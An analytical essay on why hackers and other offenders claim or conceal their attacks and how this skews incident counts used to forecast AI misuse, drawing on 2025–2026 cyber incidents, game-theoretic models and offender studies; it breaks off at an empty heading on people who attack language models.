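# Why Offenders Publicize or Conceal Their Acts, and What That Means for Forecasting AI Misuse

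## What a misuse forecast needs to know about offenders

AI misuse is the use of artificial intelligence to do deliberate harm, such as breaking into computer networks, defrauding people or passing off fabrications as real. Researchers, companies and governments try to forecast how much of it to expect, relying heavily on incidents that have already come to light. Whether an incident comes to light depends partly on whether the offender wants it known.

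Two cases from November 2026 show how widely offenders can differ in whether they publicize or conceal their acts. On 3 November, the pro-Russian hacker group NoName057(16) posted a video in which it and an allied group, Z-Pentest, took credit for hacking the equipment at the centre of a wave of attacks on European freezers (Shakirov, *Did Russian Hacktivists Claim Freezer Cyber Attacks?*, 2026). On 18 November, the Bulgarian government announced that intruders had been copying documents from its databases since 2021, and that a new monitoring system had picked up the first suspicious activity only in August 2026 (The Straits Times, *Bulgaria uncovers five-year cyberespionage operation*, 2026).

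### What a forecaster estimates

Ordinary cases like these enter a forecast of AI misuse through its baseline, meaning the harm to expect from offenders who work without AI. The forecaster then estimates the uplift, which is the extra harm an offender can do with AI compared with the same offender without it. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), the researchers split the risk into four factors. Multiplying them gives the expected harm:

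expected harm = number of actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × harm per success

The researchers warn against basing decisions on their exact numbers yet. But in their models AI raised the risk through all four factors and no single one dominated, so a forecaster needs to estimate each of them carefully. The equation in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) is similar. It multiplies the baseline volume of attacks, rather than a head-count, by the additional volume that AI makes possible, the chance of success and the harm per success. It then sums the results over the routes of attack, with weights that depend on how the developer releases the model.

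Offenders have some control over what outsiders see, and this distorts each factor differently. The number of actors, for example, can be overestimated by counting accounts. Dark Storm Team, a hacker group that became widely known in March 2025 when it claimed responsibility for an outage of the social network X, speaks through a persona called GLITCH. Telegram, the messaging service where the group publishes, banned GLITCH's account in the spring of 2025, and within about a day he was back under another. StealthMole's *Dark Storm Team* (2026) ties several accounts to this persona, so anyone counting accounts would count him several times. Counting groups can just as easily give too low a number. NoName057(16) offers cryptocurrency to Russians who attack European targets (Fadilpašić, *Russian hackers attack Europe for the Motherland*, 2026), so its name may cover a great many people.

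The numbers of attempts and successes are harder still to estimate. A group that wants applause has good reason to publish its successes and keep quiet about its failures, so its announcements make its success rate look too high. The success rate of spies probably looks too low, because defenders record the attempts they catch but not the ones they miss. For instance, *France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires* (Martin, 2026) describes an Iranian unit's attempt to put images condemning Israeli athletes on advertising screens during the 2024 Paris Olympics. French investigators know about it because someone discovered the intrusion before the images went up. The Bulgarian intrusion succeeded, and for five years no count of successful spying operations included it.

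Estimates of harm per successful attack depend on who can put a monetary value on the damage. After the first freezer attacks, in October 2026, the French supermarket chain Intermarché reported losing tens of millions of euros in a single day, according to ABC News' *France blames Iran for last month's cyberattack on supermarket fridges* (2026). Bulgaria lost some 62 million pages, including correspondence between ministries. The responsible minister said there was no evidence so far that citizens' personal data had leaked. The value of the documents to whoever holds them is unknown.

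Sorting offenders by skill does not solve the problem either. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* has five attacker tiers, from low-skill, high-volume attackers to operators at the level of a nation-state. These tiers are sensible for estimating the chance of success, but they leave out motive. Two groups in the same tier will leave very different traces if one posts videos and the other keeps silent.

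### From recorded incidents to true ones

The relation between what happened and what a forecaster can count fits in one line:

recorded incidents = true incidents × detection probability + false claims

Detection probability is the chance that an incident of a given kind enters the record a forecaster uses, such as a news archive, a security company's database or a government's annual review. An incident that the victim discovers but never reports therefore counts as undetected. ANSSI (2026), the French national cybersecurity agency, cautions that its annual overview does not cover every threat to the country.

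A forecaster has to know, or at least guess, the probability that an attack by each type of offender will be detected. Suppose hacktivists and spies each carry out 100 attacks in a year. Hacktivists announce themselves, so 80 of their attacks are recorded, along with 20 that they claim but that never took place. Spies hide, so only 10 of theirs are recorded. The record then contains ten hacktivist attacks for every spying attack, although the true numbers are equal. This is selection bias, the error that arises when recorded cases differ systematically from unrecorded ones. Collecting more records of the same sort does not remove it, because the new records have the same gap. To correct for it, the forecaster has to subtract the false claims for each type of offender and then divide by that type's detection probability. When the probability is small, the result is very sensitive to the guess: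 10 recorded spying cases imply 100 true ones at a detection probability of 10 percent and 200 at 5 percent.

The probability also changes over time. Bulgaria found its intruders after it installed the new monitoring system. A forecaster who looked only at the announcement date would see a burst of spying in 2026, although the intruders had been at work for years.

Some false claims invent or greatly exaggerate an event, as when the group TwoNet boasted of an attack on a water plant that was really a researchers' decoy. Others take credit for a real event that someone else caused. The freezer video may well be one of these. NoName057(16) had not mentioned the affected brands of equipment until a Telegram news channel suggested that Z-Pentest might be behind the attacks. The video followed within nine hours and offered no specific evidence. Shakirov finds the claim implausible but does not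 rule it out. Experts also doubted it, according to Nieuws.nl's *Russische hackers claimen vriezerhack, experts sceptisch* (2026), a Dutch report on the BBC's coverage. That report added that the groups' messages had since disappeared, but Shakirov found all of them still online. Taking credit for someone else's attack doesn't change the total number of incidents, but it attributes one to the wrong offender, which can distort a forecast that separates types of offender as much as an invented event would.

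### Disclosure, hidden acts and hidden authors

Disclosure here means any act by which an offender lets others know of an offence. Some forms of disclosure give more information than others.

A boast advertises the offender's power or skill and need not refer to any particular event. According to News' *2 pro-Russian hacker groups claim attacks on European refrigeration systems* (2026), NoName057(16) and Z-Pentest told readers that their reach extended to water supplies and power plants. A claim of responsibility ties a named offender to a specific incident, and investigators can check it against the facts. An extortion threat warns a victim of harm unless they pay. It may stay private or appear on a leak site, a website where extortionists name victims and publish stolen data to force payment. A statement of intent concerns an offence that has not happened yet. For example, in May 2026 GLITCH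 posted that Dark Storm Team would attack critical infrastructure "when I want". Such a statement gives a forecaster evidence that the offender wants to attack, but only weak evidence that they can.

A confession is an admission by an offender who could have stayed silent or whom others have already found out. The Belarusian Cyber Partisans, a group of activist hackers, made one in October 2026, a week after the Russian security company Solar named them as the likely intruders in an unnamed healthcare organisation. *Belarusian hacktivists admit to 2023 breach of Russian state healthcare network* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the group confirmed breaking into the Moscow Department of Health. Solar traced the earliest signs of the breach to early 2024 and thought the intruders might have stayed for nearly two years, while the group said it had entered in 2023 and had not tried to keep its access.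 A representative also said that the group currently had access to hundreds of systems in Russia and Belarus, which nobody could verify. The confession deserves more trust than this boast because Solar's findings support much of it.

Secrecy also has two forms: a hidden act, which nobody but the offender knows took place, and a hidden author, where people know of the act but not who did it. The Bulgarian intrusion was a hidden act until August 2026. Since then only the author has been hidden, as the minister said there was no conclusive evidence linking the intruders to a particular government or intelligence service. Reading documents leaves fewer signs than causing damage, and the intruders had entered systems that state institutions use to exchange documents, according to CP24's *Bulgaria uncovers ‘longest and largest’ recorded cyber spying operation against state* (2026).

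Sabotage rarely goes unnoticed, but identifying who did it can take longer. On 12 October 2026, attackers raised the temperature in the refrigerators of about 700 French shops, visibly spoiling the food. Four weeks later, France attributed the attack to Shahid Kaveh, a cyber unit of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps.

The two forms of secrecy affect the equation differently. When offenders hide the act, the detection probability falls and the incident is missing from the record. If they hide only their identity, the incident is recorded but attributed to "unknown" or to whoever claimed it first.

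### Types of offender

The table lists the six types of offender that recur in the evidence, with each type's main aim and what it would ordinarily want outsiders to know. These are expectations, and groups can depart from them, as the Cyber Partisans did with their long silence about Moscow.

| Type | Main aim | What the offender wants known |
|---|---|---|
| Status-seeking offender | Recognition from peers or the public | The act, and a nickname to credit for it |
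| Hoaxer | To make people believe a fabrication | An event that never happened |
| Profit-seeking criminal | Money | Nothing, or just enough to make a victim pay |
| Hacktivist | A political cause | The act, the cause and the group's name |
| Covert state actor | A government's interests, served in secret | Nothing, or the damage without its author |
| State front | A government's interests, served in public | The act, and a false or partial account of its author |

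A hoax is a deliberate fabrication presented as real, whether or not its maker later reveals it. Hacktivists are politically motivated hackers. A covert state actor is a government body, or a group working for one, that hides its role in an operation. In July 2026, France and the European Union formally accused one such body, the 16th Centre of Russia's security service, the FSB (CERT-FR, *Targeting and Compromise of French Entities Using the Turla Intrusion Set*, 2026). A state front is a persona or group that claims attacks in public while hiding its ties to a government. CyberAv3ngers presented itself as a hacktivist group, but American agencies have since identified it with the Shahid Kaveh unit, which France blames for the October freezer attacks.

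Even offenders who want credit usually want it under a nickname. GLITCH signs his threats, but the police learn very little about who he is from the signature. How hidden an author is, then, is a matter of degree, and the person behind a persona with a long public history can still be legally unidentified.

One group can belong to several types at once. Observers have described Dark Storm Team as pro-Palestinian, as close to pro-Russian hacktivists and as a business that sells attacks, and StealthMole points out that these descriptions need not contradict one another. GLITCH both announces the attacks and handles purchase enquiries. An attack claim from such a group may be propaganda, advertising or both. Profit-seeking criminals care about reputation too. In September 2026 ShinyHunters, a group that steals data for extortion, broke into the leak site of the rival Clop ransomware group and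 put its own branding there, as Waqas reported in *ShinyHunters Hacks and Defaces Clop Ransomware Leak Site* (2026). ShinyHunters may have had a commercial reason, but the break-in looks a good deal like showing off.

A forecaster therefore has to infer motive from the choice of target, the offender's own words, whether money changes hands, and technical traces, which are better evidence of who carried out an attack than of why. French prosecutors cited the attackers' use of Farsi and internet addresses linked to devices in Iran. Romania's national cybersecurity director, looking at the same campaign, thought it technically unsophisticated and did not suspect a state. DomainTools' *European Refrigeration Systems Cyber Sabotage* (2026) considers both views alongside the hacktivists' claim and concludes that outsiders can establish how the attacks worked far better than who carried them out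 or why. According to DomainTools, the method was so simple that almost anyone who came across the exposed equipment could have used it, so it does little to narrow down the type of offender. The French attribution also leaves open who was behind the November wave, which the agencies' report does not address. A cautious forecaster would record the October attacks as probably Iranian and the November ones as unresolved.

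The main kinds of evidence about offenders can disagree because each covers different people. Interviews cover offenders who are willing to talk, forum posts and public claims cover those who publish, and investigators' reports cover intrusions that somebody noticed. An AI company sees what happens on its own systems but not what people do with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run themselves. Two sources may therefore give opposite impressions of how common or talkative a type of offender is, and both may be right about the offenders they cover.

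## Theories of why offenders claim or hide their acts

Sociologists, economists and political scientists have asked when offenders benefit from being known. Most study a single audience, such as the offender's partners or a rival government. The choice of audience matters because an offender may want one group to know about an act and another not to.

### Proving oneself to partners

In *Codes of the Underworld* (2009), the sociologist Diego Gambetta argues that criminals use signals to find partners they can trust, because they can't freely advertise their services or ask a court to enforce an agreement, and the police may be listening. These signals are things that a genuine criminal would be willing to show and an impostor would not. Tattoos, scars and past crimes can all serve as credentials. In an interview excerpted by The Society Pages, Gambetta gave the example of online paedophile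 rings that require newcomers to supply incriminating images, which an undercover officer would be unlikely to do.

Disclosing a crime can also guarantee a promise. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a kidnapper who wants to free his prisoner but fears that the prisoner will talk. The prisoner can confess a crime of his own, so that each can denounce the other. Gambetta and Przepiorka (2019), in *Sharing Compromising Information as a Cooperative Strategy*, tested the idea on 186 students in Bologna, who decided in pairs whether to enter a joint venture. If either stayed out, both earned €4.50. If both went in, a coin toss chose one of them to either share the proceeds (€6.50 each) or keep them (€8.50, while the partner lost €1). Two selfish players should stay out, because going in would earn each of them only €3.75 on average.

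After eight rounds the experimenters labelled the 94 students who had chosen to cheat at least three times "hawks" and the others "doves". In later rounds some players could choose to reveal their label before playing, and some of those who met a revealed hawk could then pay €0.50 to fine that hawk €4. When fines were possible, hawks who revealed themselves to each other cooperated about as often as doves did. Without fines they mostly cheated, so the label worked as a bond only because it exposed its owner to punishment.

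Most hawks nevertheless kept their label hidden, and they revealed it less often when fines were possible. Students playing for small sums are a poor guide to experienced criminals, who may have learned from bad experience how valuable a shared secret can be. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people disclose whenever it would benefit them.

Outsiders rarely see disclosures of this kind. Gambetta and Przepiorka point out that the bond holds only while the police do not know about the crime, since threatening to tell the police what they already know is useless. If Gambetta's account is right, offenders probably disclose a good deal to one another, but very little of it would reach a forecaster's records.

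### Efficiency against security

Every partner who learns of a crime could leak it. Morselli, Giguère and Petit (2007) described the problem as a trade-off between efficiency and security. A network whose members all talk to one another can coordinate quickly and do more business, but a single arrest exposes more of it. Dividing the network into small, separate parts limits that exposure but slows its work. *How to Organize Crime* (Baccara and Bar-Isaac, 2006) models the same problem formally and finds that either a hierarchy or a set of isolated cells can be the best arrangement.

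Researchers often illustrate the trade-off by contrasting terrorists with drug traffickers. A terrorist cell can wait a long time for one attack and keep contact to a minimum, whereas traffickers need a steady flow of deals. The evidence for this contrast is mixed. *Dynamic Patterns of Terrorist Networks* studied eleven Islamist attack networks and found that they became better connected as the attack approached, so a group's caution can change with the stage of its plan. In *A simulation approach to assess law enforcement intervention impact*, Manzi and Calderoni (2026) conclude from earlier work that terrorist and criminal groups do not differ consistently.

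Manzi and Calderoni then simulated drug trafficking organisations over five years, using details from a police investigation into a Camorra group in Naples. The efficient organisations did better when enforcement was light. The secure ones were more likely to survive when police arrested more people, and their low exposure also delayed the arrests. If real groups respond in the same way, heavier policing leaves behind the quieter groups, and the probability of detection may fall when a forecaster expects it to rise. Manzi and Calderoni also observe that most research describes networks that police had already disrupted, often relying on a single investigation. This research therefore leaves out groups that hid successfully.

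One member of a group can also expose the others. *Cosa Nostra Courts* (Thompson, 2022) uses declassified FBI reports to explain how the American Mafia dealt with this problem. The Mafia's most valuable advantage was its low profile, which let all its members meet and plan without arousing suspicion. But a member who settled a quarrel violently suffered only part of the harm from the investigation that followed. The Mafia therefore enforced a code of silence, usually by killing members who broke it, and set up internal courts to settle disputes before they turned violent. Thompson writes about violence, but boasting creates much the same problem, because the boaster gets all the admiration while the whole group runs the added risk.

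### Making victims pay

A ransomware crew, which locks a victim's files and demands money for unlocking them, needs a stranger to trust its promise. Cartwright and Cartwright (2019), in *Ransomware and Reputation*, model this as a game that the criminal repeats with a new victim each time. The criminal demands a ransom, the victim decides whether to pay, and the criminal decides whether to return the files. Returning them has a cost, partly because victims need help with unlocking them. A victim pays only if

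ransom < value of the files × believed chance of getting them back

A ransomware victim who values their files at $10,000 will pay up to $5,000 if they think the chance of getting them back is 50 percent, and up to $9,000 if they think it is 90 percent. A better reputation for returning files can therefore be worth $4,000 to the crew from that one victim.

Whether a crew bothers to earn such a reputation depends on how victims form their beliefs. If they cannot tell one crew from another, a crew gains nothing by returning files, so it takes the money and keeps them locked. Victims eventually learn this and stop paying anyone. At the other extreme, victims recognise the crew, and a single broken promise ruins its name for good. Returning the files then pays if

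δ > c / (E + c)

where δ is what a dollar earned from the next victim is worth to the crew today, c is the cost of returning the files and E is the expected profit from the next victim. When c is one percent of the most that any victim would value their files at, δ needs to be only a few hundredths, so even a very impatient crew would keep its word.

Cartwright and Cartwright also simulated cases between these extremes, in which victims look at how the crew treated the last few people who paid. Always returning the files earned the most in the long run, but never returning them earned more when the crew cared mainly about quick money and victims were slow to learn. Survey evidence from 2018 suggested that victims who paid recovered their data about half the time. Cartwright and Cartwright interpret this as a mix of crews that plan for the long term and crews that want quick money.

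A crew that keeps its promises wants a brand so that victims can look up its reputation. The brand makes the crew known without identifying its members. Rivals have reason to imitate the brand, and the crew has reason to get rid of rivals who cause confusion about it. ShinyHunters may have had a similar motive for defacing Clop's leak site.

The argument weakens when a crew has income besides ransoms. According to *Game Theory of Data-selling Ransomware*, reputation is critical when attackers only lock files but much less important when they can also sell stolen data. Such a crew may still want fame, but it has less reason to want a reputation for honesty.

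### States and political groups

Poznansky and Perkoski (2016), in *Attribution and Secrecy in Cyberspace*, separate two decisions that people often treat as one. Attackers usually have to keep a cyberattack secret while planning and carrying it out, because a target that knows what is coming can fix the weakness. Whether to claim credit afterwards is a political choice. The distinction resembles the one between hiding an act and hiding who did it. Poznansky and Perkoski developed the argument in a 2018 journal article, *Rethinking Secrecy in Cyberspace*.

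In their account, the political choice depends first on whether the attacker needs the target to do something. Spies don't need this. When hackers stole the personal data of millions of American federal employees in 2014 and 2015, the operation worked whether or not the United States changed its behaviour, and a claim could only have endangered further access. China, the main suspect, denied involvement. By contrast, a government that wants to coerce another can't usefully threaten a specific attack, since the target would prepare for it, but it can claim a past attack to show that it could carry out others.

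Such a government may prefer to claim in private, by leaving a signature or sending a quiet message. The target can then give in without public humiliation and faces less pressure to retaliate. Poznansky and Perkoski admit that private claims make their theory hard to test, because outsiders can't tell whether a victim doesn't know who attacked or is only pretending not to.

Offenders who use coercion tend to claim credit for their acts, but blackmail with stolen material is an exception. In 2014 a group calling itself the Guardians of Peace demanded that the film studio Sony withdraw *The Interview*, a comedy about killing North Korea's leader. North Korea, the main suspect, denied involvement, but the demand still partly succeeded. Sony knew the hackers had its emails, so the threat was credible whoever they were.

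The second consideration is whether the attacker is a state. Political groups outside government should claim attacks more often than states do, because people doubt their abilities, so they need the credit more, and because their members are harder to punish. For example, investigators traced the 2007 cyberattacks on Estonia to groups in Russia, but the Russian authorities refused to hand anyone over. Ordinary criminals, by contrast, do best when nobody notices them and they can use the same method again.

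In UConn Today's *Claiming Credit for Cyberattacks*, Perkoski applied the theory to the 2016 American presidential election. He argued that Russia wanted to influence events rather than draw attention to a cause, and that doubt about who was responsible made it hard for the United States to take a firm stance. He also thought it might be 30 or 40 years before declassified documents show what several governments were doing. The theory is plausible and fits its examples, but those examples are all operations that somebody noticed.

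Offenders can also avoid both claiming and denying an act. Joseph Brown and Tanisha Fazal point out in *#SorryNotSorry* (2021) that states accused of cyberattacks typically refuse to comment or issue a "non-denial denial", a statement that sounds like a denial without being one. By remaining a suspect, a state lets its rivals believe that it is able and willing to carry out such attacks, while avoiding much of the risk of escalation that an open admission would bring. This explains, as a simple choice between credit and secrecy can't, why a government with nothing to gain from an admission might still decline to deny an attack.

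Victims also influence whether an attack becomes public. Gil Baram's *A sliding scale of secrecy* places the choices of both attacker and defender on a scale from silence to full publicity with attribution, and illustrates them with the cyberattacks that Iran and Israel exchanged in 2020 and 2021. Each combination of choices suits particular circumstances on the two sides, and a security company or another third party may expose an operation before either government has decided what to say. Public accounts can also be wrong. Observers first attributed one explosion from this period to a cyberattack, but later claims blamed a smuggled bomb. One conflict can't show how common each combination is, but if some governments announce intrusions and others keep them quiet, the detection probability for the same kind of attack will differ between countries.

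### A decision rule

These accounts fit together if one compares what an offender gets by staying silent with what they get by claiming. Both choices bring the proceeds of the offence itself and the ordinary risk of punishment, so these cancel out. What remains is the difference that the claim makes:

**Decision rule: claim if a + r > Δq·S + A**

Here a is the value of the attention, and r is the gain in credibility with partners, victims or rival governments. Δq is the added chance of being caught or punished, S is how much that would hurt the offender, and A is the value of the access the offender would lose by claiming the act. Gambetta, Cartwright and Cartwright, and Poznansky and Perkoski all write mainly about r, each considering a different audience. The research on efficiency and security is mostly about Δq.

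The table applies the rule to three offenders. All the numbers are invented, and the unit is arbitrary.

| Offender | a | r | Δq | S | A | a + r | Δq·S + A | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website defacer | 10 | 2 | 0.02 | 200 | 1 | 12 | 5 | Claim |
| Extortion crew | 1 | 60 | 0.05 | 500 | 5 | 61 | 30 | Claim |
| Spying unit | 0 | 5 | 0.25 | 200 | 500 | 5 | 550 | Stay silent |

The defacer replaces a web page with a slogan and signs it with a nickname. The owner will restore the page whether or not it is signed, so the access is worth almost nothing. If the police got better at tracing nicknames and Δq rose to 0.1, the right-hand side would be 21 and the defacer would do better to stay anonymous.

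The extortion crew is deciding whether to attack under a known brand, and r is the extra money the brand brings in from later victims. If the crew found a buyer for stolen data and r fell to 20, the left-hand side would be 21, below the 30 on the right, and the crew would drop the brand.

The spying unit would stay silent even if it did not fear punishment, because claiming the act would end its access. Once defenders lock it out, A falls to zero and the comparison is an r of 5 against 50. The act is no longer hidden, but the unit still has good reason to hide that it was responsible. If its government wanted to frighten the victim into a concession and r were 80, the unit would claim responsibility.

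An offender can use the same rule to choose between ways of claiming, by working out a + r − Δq·S − A for each and comparing the results with zero, the value of complete silence. Suppose a government has just sabotaged a factory and has no access left to lose, so A is zero, and S is 200. An open claim that brings 70 in attention and credibility but raises the risk by 0.5 is worth −30. A claim through a state front that brings 50 and raises the risk by 0.1 is worth 30. A refusal to comment that brings 15 and raises the risk by 0.02 is worth 11. The government would therefore use the front.

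A simple example illustrates Thompson's point about shared secrecy. Suppose a boast benefits one member of a ten-person crew by 5 units and harms the crew by 30 in total. If the harm falls equally on everyone, the boaster bears only 3 units of it, so he boasts although the crew as a whole loses 25. In practice the police would probably start with him, which would increase his share of the harm and give him more reason to keep quiet.

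Nobody can observe a or r directly, so one can make the rule fit any behaviour after the fact by choosing suitable values. If an offender claimed an act, for example, one can conclude that he must have valued attention. To avoid this, a forecaster has to set the values beforehand from visible facts, such as whether the offender needs payment, whether the access has lasting value and whether the offender lives somewhere that prosecutes hackers. Offenders may also not calculate at all, as the Bologna hawks suggest, and their own accounts of their motives are one way to check this.

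### What the evidence could show

If the rule is roughly right, offenders who still profit from their access should stay quiet until they lose it or use it to cause visible damage. Groups that regularly announce, with proof, intrusions they are still using would be evidence against the rule. The Belarusian Cyber Partisans claimed current access to hundreds of systems, but they offered no proof and too little detail to put much of that access at risk.

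Political groups outside government can be expected to claim acts more often than states do. Their claims can also be expected to compete, since a group can gain credit for an event it had no part in. A group that makes a false claim loses no access and may face little risk of punishment, so the main restraint is the chance that its audience finds out. This can be examined in terrorism, where Kearns, Conlon and Young have studied both false claims and unclaimed attacks.

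Extortion crews with a recognisable name should keep their promises more reliably than crews without one, and crews that can sell stolen data should care less about keeping them. Both predictions could be tested against what happens to victims after they pay, if enough victims were willing to report it.

Claims should also become rarer, or move to private channels, when punishment becomes more likely. Researchers could test this by comparing claims in the months before and after a wave of arrests. Public claims would fall whether offenders stopped claiming or stopped offending, so researchers would have to separate the two groups.

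Theories that link governments with secrecy have trouble explaining states that want to be noticed. The Iranian unit that targeted advertising screens during the Paris Olympics wanted an audience, so a was high. Perkoski's argument assumes that a was low for Russia in 2016. A government can also seek attention while keeping Δq low, as Iran did through its front CyberAv3ngers. Because states run both attention-seeking and secret operations, a forecaster needs a separate detection probability for each kind.

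Other criminals want silence. A thief who empties accounts has no victim to persuade and often no audience to impress, and the Mafia treated a low profile as its main asset. Public boasts and leak sites come from criminals for whom a + r is large, so anyone judging from them will overestimate how much criminals in general care about fame.

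## Interviews and surveys of hackers and other offenders

Offenders' own accounts are the most direct evidence of how much they value attention, the quantity *a* in the decision rule, but these accounts are hard to get. Cybercriminals are an elusive population, according to *Fieldwork Experiences Researching Cybercriminals* (2023), and few studies involve talking to them. Most existing accounts come from teenagers the police had already caught or from hackers who sign their work.

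### Teenagers known to the police

*Pathways Into Cyber Crime* (2017), a report by the National Crime Agency, which investigates serious and organised crime in Britain, draws on interviews with offenders, the agency's own intelligence and earlier academic studies. The agency warned that the number of interviews was fairly small. The interviewees were people police had arrested or cautioned for computer crimes, according to BBC News' *Free hacking tools 'help young into cyber-crime'*. The agency also drew on many more "cease and desist" visits to people on the fringes of hacking. The average age of suspects in its cybercrime cases was 17 in 2015, compared with 37 in drugs cases and 39 in economic crime cases, according to Help Net Security's *What motivates youngsters to get into cybercrime?*

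Few of these offenders had tried to make money directly from hacking. Many liked solving programming problems and getting better at it, and others wanted to prove themselves to their peers. One, who had run "booter" sites that gamers use to knock rivals offline, said curiosity had driven him. Another, whom the agency called Subject 7, said "it made me popular".

These hackers mostly wanted an audience of other young hackers. Someone who wants praise from a few dozen people in a chat group has no need to tell a newspaper, and may have good reason not to tell the victim. Much of this talk, like that of the criminals Gambetta describes, would never reach a forecaster's records.

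Many also saw hacking as a victimless crime and thought they were unlikely to be caught. An offender who believes this sets Δq, the added risk that comes with a claim, close to zero, so even a little admiration is enough reason to boast. Subject 1, who belonged to a group that sold attack tools, told officers that a warning would have made him stop. This is easy to say after an arrest, but it fits the idea that he had underestimated the risk.

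In *Youth Pathways into Cyber Crime in the UK* (2022), the National Crime Agency took broadly the same view of motives, judging with moderate confidence that recognition and a sense of belonging were likely to be key reasons why young people moved on to further offences. Of 67 young people involved in denial-of-service attacks, which flood a computer with traffic until it stops responding, eight went on to more serious offences. Of 188 people reported to the agency's cybercrime unit for preventive work between 2017 and 2020, officers had identified nine who offended again. Both figures include only later offences known to police.

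In the 188 cases, the skill of the offenders also varied with who found them. Almost all of those the cybercrime unit found itself had done something simple, such as paying for a denial-of-service attack. The more skilled offenders tended to come to its attention through schools and local police. Teachers may have noticed abilities that an investigator tracing the customers of an attack service would not see.

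Some young people who used these services did not know they were breaking the law. They had no reason to hide what they did, so their openness is weak evidence that they wanted fame. A forecaster who treats every openly discussed offence as a boast would overestimate *a* for this group.

### Hackers who report their own work

A much larger body of evidence comes from Zone-H, an online archive where people report websites they have defaced. They can pick a reason from a short list: fun, the challenge, wanting to be the best defacer, patriotism, politics, revenge, or no answer.

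van de Weijer, Holt and Leukfeldt (2020), in *An Examination of Motivation and Routine Activity Theory to Account for Cyberattacks*, analysed 138,361 defacements of websites in the Netherlands between January 2011 and April 2017. They were testing a theory that crime happens when a motivated offender meets a suitable target that nobody is guarding. Their statistical models related each declared motive to features of the target, such as how visible and how accessible it was. The results supported the theory only in part, but defacers who declared different motives did choose different targets. That is some reason to take the declared motives seriously, because hackers who picked a reason at random would not show such a pattern. It does not prove that they were honest. Someone who defaced a site out of boredom might well prefer to call it politics.

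Researchers at the Dutch crime research institute NSCR studied 66,553 hackers who had reported 2.7 million defacements, about 41 each on average, and sorted them into six groups by offending pattern. The most persistent group gave "want to be the best defacers" as a reason relatively often, and was less likely than the others to deface a site's homepage. Perhaps hackers who compete on numbers are happy with any page, while those with a message want visitors to see it. If the persistent hackers account for a large share of the defacements, status-seeking will look more common in a count of incidents than in a count of people. A forecaster who multiplies the number of actors by the attempts per actor therefore needs to know whether a survey's figures on motive count people or incidents.

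Politics seems to matter most among hacktivists. *Hacktivism and website defacement*, a 2017 study by Romagna and van den Hout, combined several interviews with hacktivists and security experts, a decoy server, and data on more than 7 million defacements archived on Zone-H. Social and political motives were the most important, but thrill-seeking and self-esteem also played a considerable part. The hacktivists seemed to choose targets that were easy to hack or likely to attract attention.

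None of this can show how often defacers disclose what they do, because Zone-H includes only defacements that somebody chose to report. Defacement is also an unusual crime, since its purpose is to change something the public can see.

### Workers without an audience

*Crime is boring* points out that researchers interested in motive tend to study people in prominent roles, such as those who find weaknesses and break into systems. Much of the work in cybercrime is less glamorous. In *On the Motivations and Challenges of Affiliates Involved in Cybercrime*, Paquet-Clouston and García (2022) studied affiliates, the many individuals to whom pay-per-install services outsource the spreading of malicious programs. An affiliate has to satisfy the service that pays them, and gains nothing obvious from being known to anyone else.

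A separate study, *The Mass Effect*, used chat logs from people involved in Geost, a malware campaign that infected hundreds of thousands of Android users. According to ZDNET's *Researchers turn the spotlight on the hidden workers of the cybercrime world*, they wrote code or drove traffic to fake websites because it was an easy way to make money. Chat logs have an advantage over interviews here because the workers were writing to one another at the time, with no police officer or academic to impress. But researchers could read these logs only because somebody had uncovered Geost.

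### Lapsus$

Lapsus$ was a loosely organised group, with several teenage members, that attacked dozens of well-known companies and government agencies in 2021 and 2022. It announced its break-ins to tens of thousands of followers on Telegram. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023) draws on evidence from nearly 40 organisations and individuals, including victims, police and security researchers, and on about 130 public sources. The Board was an American panel of officials and industry experts. Its findings about motive are mostly the judgements of outsiders, presented alongside the group's public posts.

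Lapsus$ claimed that it wanted only money, but it rarely followed up on its payment demands and held polls on whom to attack next. In some cases, according to Microsoft (2022), it published stolen data without trying to extort the victim. The researchers the Board consulted thought that notoriety, amusement and ideology were also plausible motives. For example, radical opposition to Brazil's pandemic policies, expressed in chats, may explain an attack on the Brazilian health ministry in December 2021.

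Seeking fame need not have conflicted with seeking money, since humiliating a famous company raised the group's standing among other criminals. Its members may also have had different motives. The Board received no information that would settle the question.

Lapsus$ lost access at least once because it publicized an intrusion. In March 2022 it announced that it had broken into Microsoft and taken source code. Microsoft was already investigating the compromised account, but the announcement led its staff to act faster and interrupt the intrusion. Lapsus$ gave up *A*, the value of its access, for attention. This is only weak evidence against the decision rule, because it is a single case and Lapsus$ may have cared more about attention than access. Even so, a forecaster who believed the group's stated motive would have set *a* too low and expected silence.

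The effect of publicity on arrests is harder to establish. On 24 March 2022, City of London Police announced that they had arrested seven people in connection with Lapsus$. Five days later the group declared itself "back from vacation" and posted a screenshot of stolen data. Police charged two teenagers on 1 April. The group posted publicly less often after the March arrests, but it continued its attacks. In September 2022 researchers saw it attack one organisation and steal and leak material from a video game company. Police arrested a 17-year-old in Oxfordshire that month, and Brazilian police arrested a suspected member in October.

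Lapsus$ appears to have been inactive since then. The FBI thinks the arrests are the likely reason, while the Cyber Safety Review Board could not rule out that remaining members had lowered their profile, joined other groups or changed their name. Anyone measuring crime by counting public claims between April and September 2022 would have inferred a decline from the group's fewer messages, although at least some members were still able and willing to attack large companies.

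The Board traced one arrest to a victim that passed information to foreign police through an FBI contact, not to anything the group had posted. Boasting may have contributed to the arrest indirectly by making Lapsus$ a priority for investigators. The boasting did not stop when the risk became obvious. Lanterman (2023) notes that a court found that an 18-year-old from Oxford had been a member, and that he had leaked clips of an unreleased game while on bail. Someone on bail faces a large Δq by any reasonable estimate, so he either valued the attention very highly or was not weighing the risk at all.

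A case from 2025 links publicity to an arrest more directly. In June of that year, American prosecutors unsealed charges accusing a British man, whom French police had arrested in February, of being IntelBroker, a prominent seller of stolen data on a hacking forum. According to the criminal complaint, an undercover agent bought data from IntelBroker, and investigators traced the payment to an account opened with the man's identity document. IntelBroker advertised more to attract customers than to boast, but the agent could make the purchase only because of that advertising.

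### People who attack language models

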